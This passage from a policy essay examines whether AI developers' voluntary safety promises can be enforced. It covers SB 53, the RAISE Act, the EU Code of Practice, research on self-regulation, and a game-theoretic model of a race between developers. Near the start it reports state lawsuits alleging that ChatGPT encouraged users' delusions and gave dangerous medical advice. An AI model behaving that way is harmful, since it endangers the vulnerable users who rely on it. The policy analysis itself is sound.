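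*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

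If the states win, AI companies will have a strong reason to check what they tell customers about safety. But the alleged victims are ChatGPT's users and people close to them, so a victory would not establish that states can use the same laws against a company that broke its promise to protect model weights.

### Writing the promise into law

In May 2025 Anthropic revised its safety framework in ways that outside observers saw as weakening it. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. SB 53 partly changed that when it took effect on 1 January 2026.

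California's law requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and explain why. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), they must also send risk assessments of their use of AI models to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have to report serious safety incidents. Employees who suffer retaliation for raising concerns can sue, according to the law firm Steptoe.

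Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and also cover false or misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A company that falsely claims to have followed its framework can therefore face a penalty even if no customer read the claim. This closes a gap in deception law, which covers only material claims.

The law still leaves much of the framework's content to the company. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, the watchdog that grades the Seoul signatories, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with high hacking ability, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that theframework required those safeguards only if such a model could also act on its own for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied. The attorney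 general could now take this dispute to court, whereas a year earlier it would have been a matter of OpenAI's reputation. The argument in court would still be about the meaning of a text that OpenAI wrote.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, so New York cannot enforce them yet.

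The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company can show that it is doing so by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, assess risks before releasing a model and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act and must demonstrate its compliance in another way.

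The commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties took effect. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

In the earlier example, the careless company has annual revenue of 2.4 billion dollars. Waiting for outside tests would cost it 300 million dollars, while breaking its promise would cost it 200 million in lost business if customers found out. A fine of 1 million dollars barely changes that calculation. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would add 72 million, bringing the total to 272 million, so the company would still save money by breaking its promise even if it were certain to get caught. The commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which might worry the company more than the fine.

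### Regulators who are watching

Legal pressure can make companies more likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Those that had committed to finding and reporting their own violations were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors.

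Plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment to self-regulate if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked least well at the plants where the public most needed it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can supplement ordinary enforcement but not replace it.

The finding about threats raises doubts about AI pledges, several of which came when governments were openly considering regulation. Companies that sign to avoid a law may be less committed than those that sign from conviction. But in the study, regulators threatened particular plants, which differs from a general prospect of new legislation.

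The closest evidence from AI is a survey of start-ups, *Ethical AI development* (2022), in which 58% had a set of AI principles. Those that had experience with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and shared data with large technology firms were more likely to have made a sacrifice to follow their principles, such as dropping training data or turning down business. Experience with the law may have led them to take written rules seriously. They may also have had more customers in Europe, or investors who insisted on caution, which could also explain the difference.

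### A race in which promises bind

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine when promises can make a race between AI developers safer. Two developers compete for a large prize, *B*, which a safe developer needs *W* rounds to reach. Taking precautions costs a developer *c* each round. Skipping them avoids that cost and makes the developer *s* times as fast, but carries a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The two also share a small income, *b*, each round in proportion to their speed.

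In their main example, *B* = 10,000, *W* = 100, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *b* = 4. With a 50% risk of disaster, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| Developer and rival | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | *B*/2*W* − *c* + *b*/2 = 50 − 1 + 2 | 51 |
| Safe, rival unsafe | −*c* + *b*/(*s* + 1) = −1 + 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, rival safe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) = 0.5 × 152.4 | 76.2 |
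| Both unsafe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) = 0.5 × 77 | 38.5 |

Each developer does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, but if both skip them, each gets a payoff of 38.5 instead of the 51 it would get if both took precautions. With these numbers, this conflict arises when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers learn to be safe without any rules. Below it, both do better when both skip precautions, so punishing every unsafe developer would make them worse off.

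Because regulators often can't tell how high the risk is, Han and colleagues model a race in which two developers first choose whether to commit to safety. The commitment holds only if both agree. Developers that refuse can skip precautions without punishment, but those that commit and then skip them are slowed down.

Much of the effect comes from developers that act safely only if their rival has also committed. If a company facing one of them refuses to commit, its rival races too, and both get a payoff of 38.5 instead of the company getting the 76.2 it would get by racing alone. Committing gives it 51, minus a small deduction for making the agreement. If the risk is only 10%, racing together gives each company 69.3, so both refuse to commit.

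Without punishment, a developer would still benefit from committing and then cheating. In one version of Han and colleagues' model, the honest developer punishes the cheat, which reduces the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and its own from 1 to 0.7, leaving the honest developer faster. If punishing slowed the honest developer by a full unit, it would stop altogether, so it is much better for an outside institution to punish the cheat, as in the other version. Han and colleagues find that commitments with punishment lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they consider for a short race.

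This success depends on developers being able to see whether a rival cheated in the previous round and then slow that rival down. In practice, outsiders may never learn that a company skipped a test. The success also depends on a model that covers only two developers at a time and assumes that they gradually copy whichever strategies have the highest payoffs.

The model's most serious problem is that in a disaster the unsafe developer loses its winnings and no one else is affected. Racing at a 10% risk looks beneficial only because the calculation leaves out the public. With the same numbers, if a disaster also did outsiders damage worth more than about two and a half times the prize, it would be better for both developers to be safe. A catastrophe could easily do that much damage, but developers free to refuse the commitment would still race.

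In the 2022 journal version, Han and colleagues write that the commitments they model go beyond the usual idea of soft law and are closer to legally enforced rules. The model therefore better supports something like the EU's code, which is voluntary to sign but backed by a regulator, than the White House or Seoul pledges. It also shows how a promise that depends on rivals can work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some promises conditional on what competitors do, but neither can punish a competitor that cheats.

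### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company can avoid liability for breaking a promise by not making one. This does little harm if the company would have broken the promise anyway. It does harm when a careful company stops making promises, because the company then has less reason to be careful.

In the earlier example, the careful company made 18 million dollars a year in profit by promising to wait for outside tests. Suppose it has a 5% chance each year of breaking the promise by accident, and that the resulting lawsuits would cost 400 million. The expected cost is 20 million a year, which turns the profit into a loss of 2 million. The company withdraws the promise, loses the customers the promise attracted, and no longer has a commercial reason to wait.

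In 1998 an activist named Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the state's false advertising laws could apply to those statements. While the case was unresolved, Nike declined to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. It settled for $1.5 million in 2003, before any court had decided whether the statements were false. Until Nike resumed public reporting in 2005, outsiders knew less about its factories.

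California's SB 53 reduces the legal risk of making commitments by exempting false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. It also requires large developers in California to publish a framework, so they can't avoid that risk by staying silent. But because they must follow their own frameworks, they have a reason to make them vaguer or less ambitious.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, even where it went beyond the law. The company can therefore keep ambitious promises in one document while SB 53 binds it only to the other. Two months later it loosened the voluntary policy. It did not cite liability as a reason, and separating the documents should have reduced that concern. The separation also means that California has the least power to enforce the promises most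 likely to go beyond the law.
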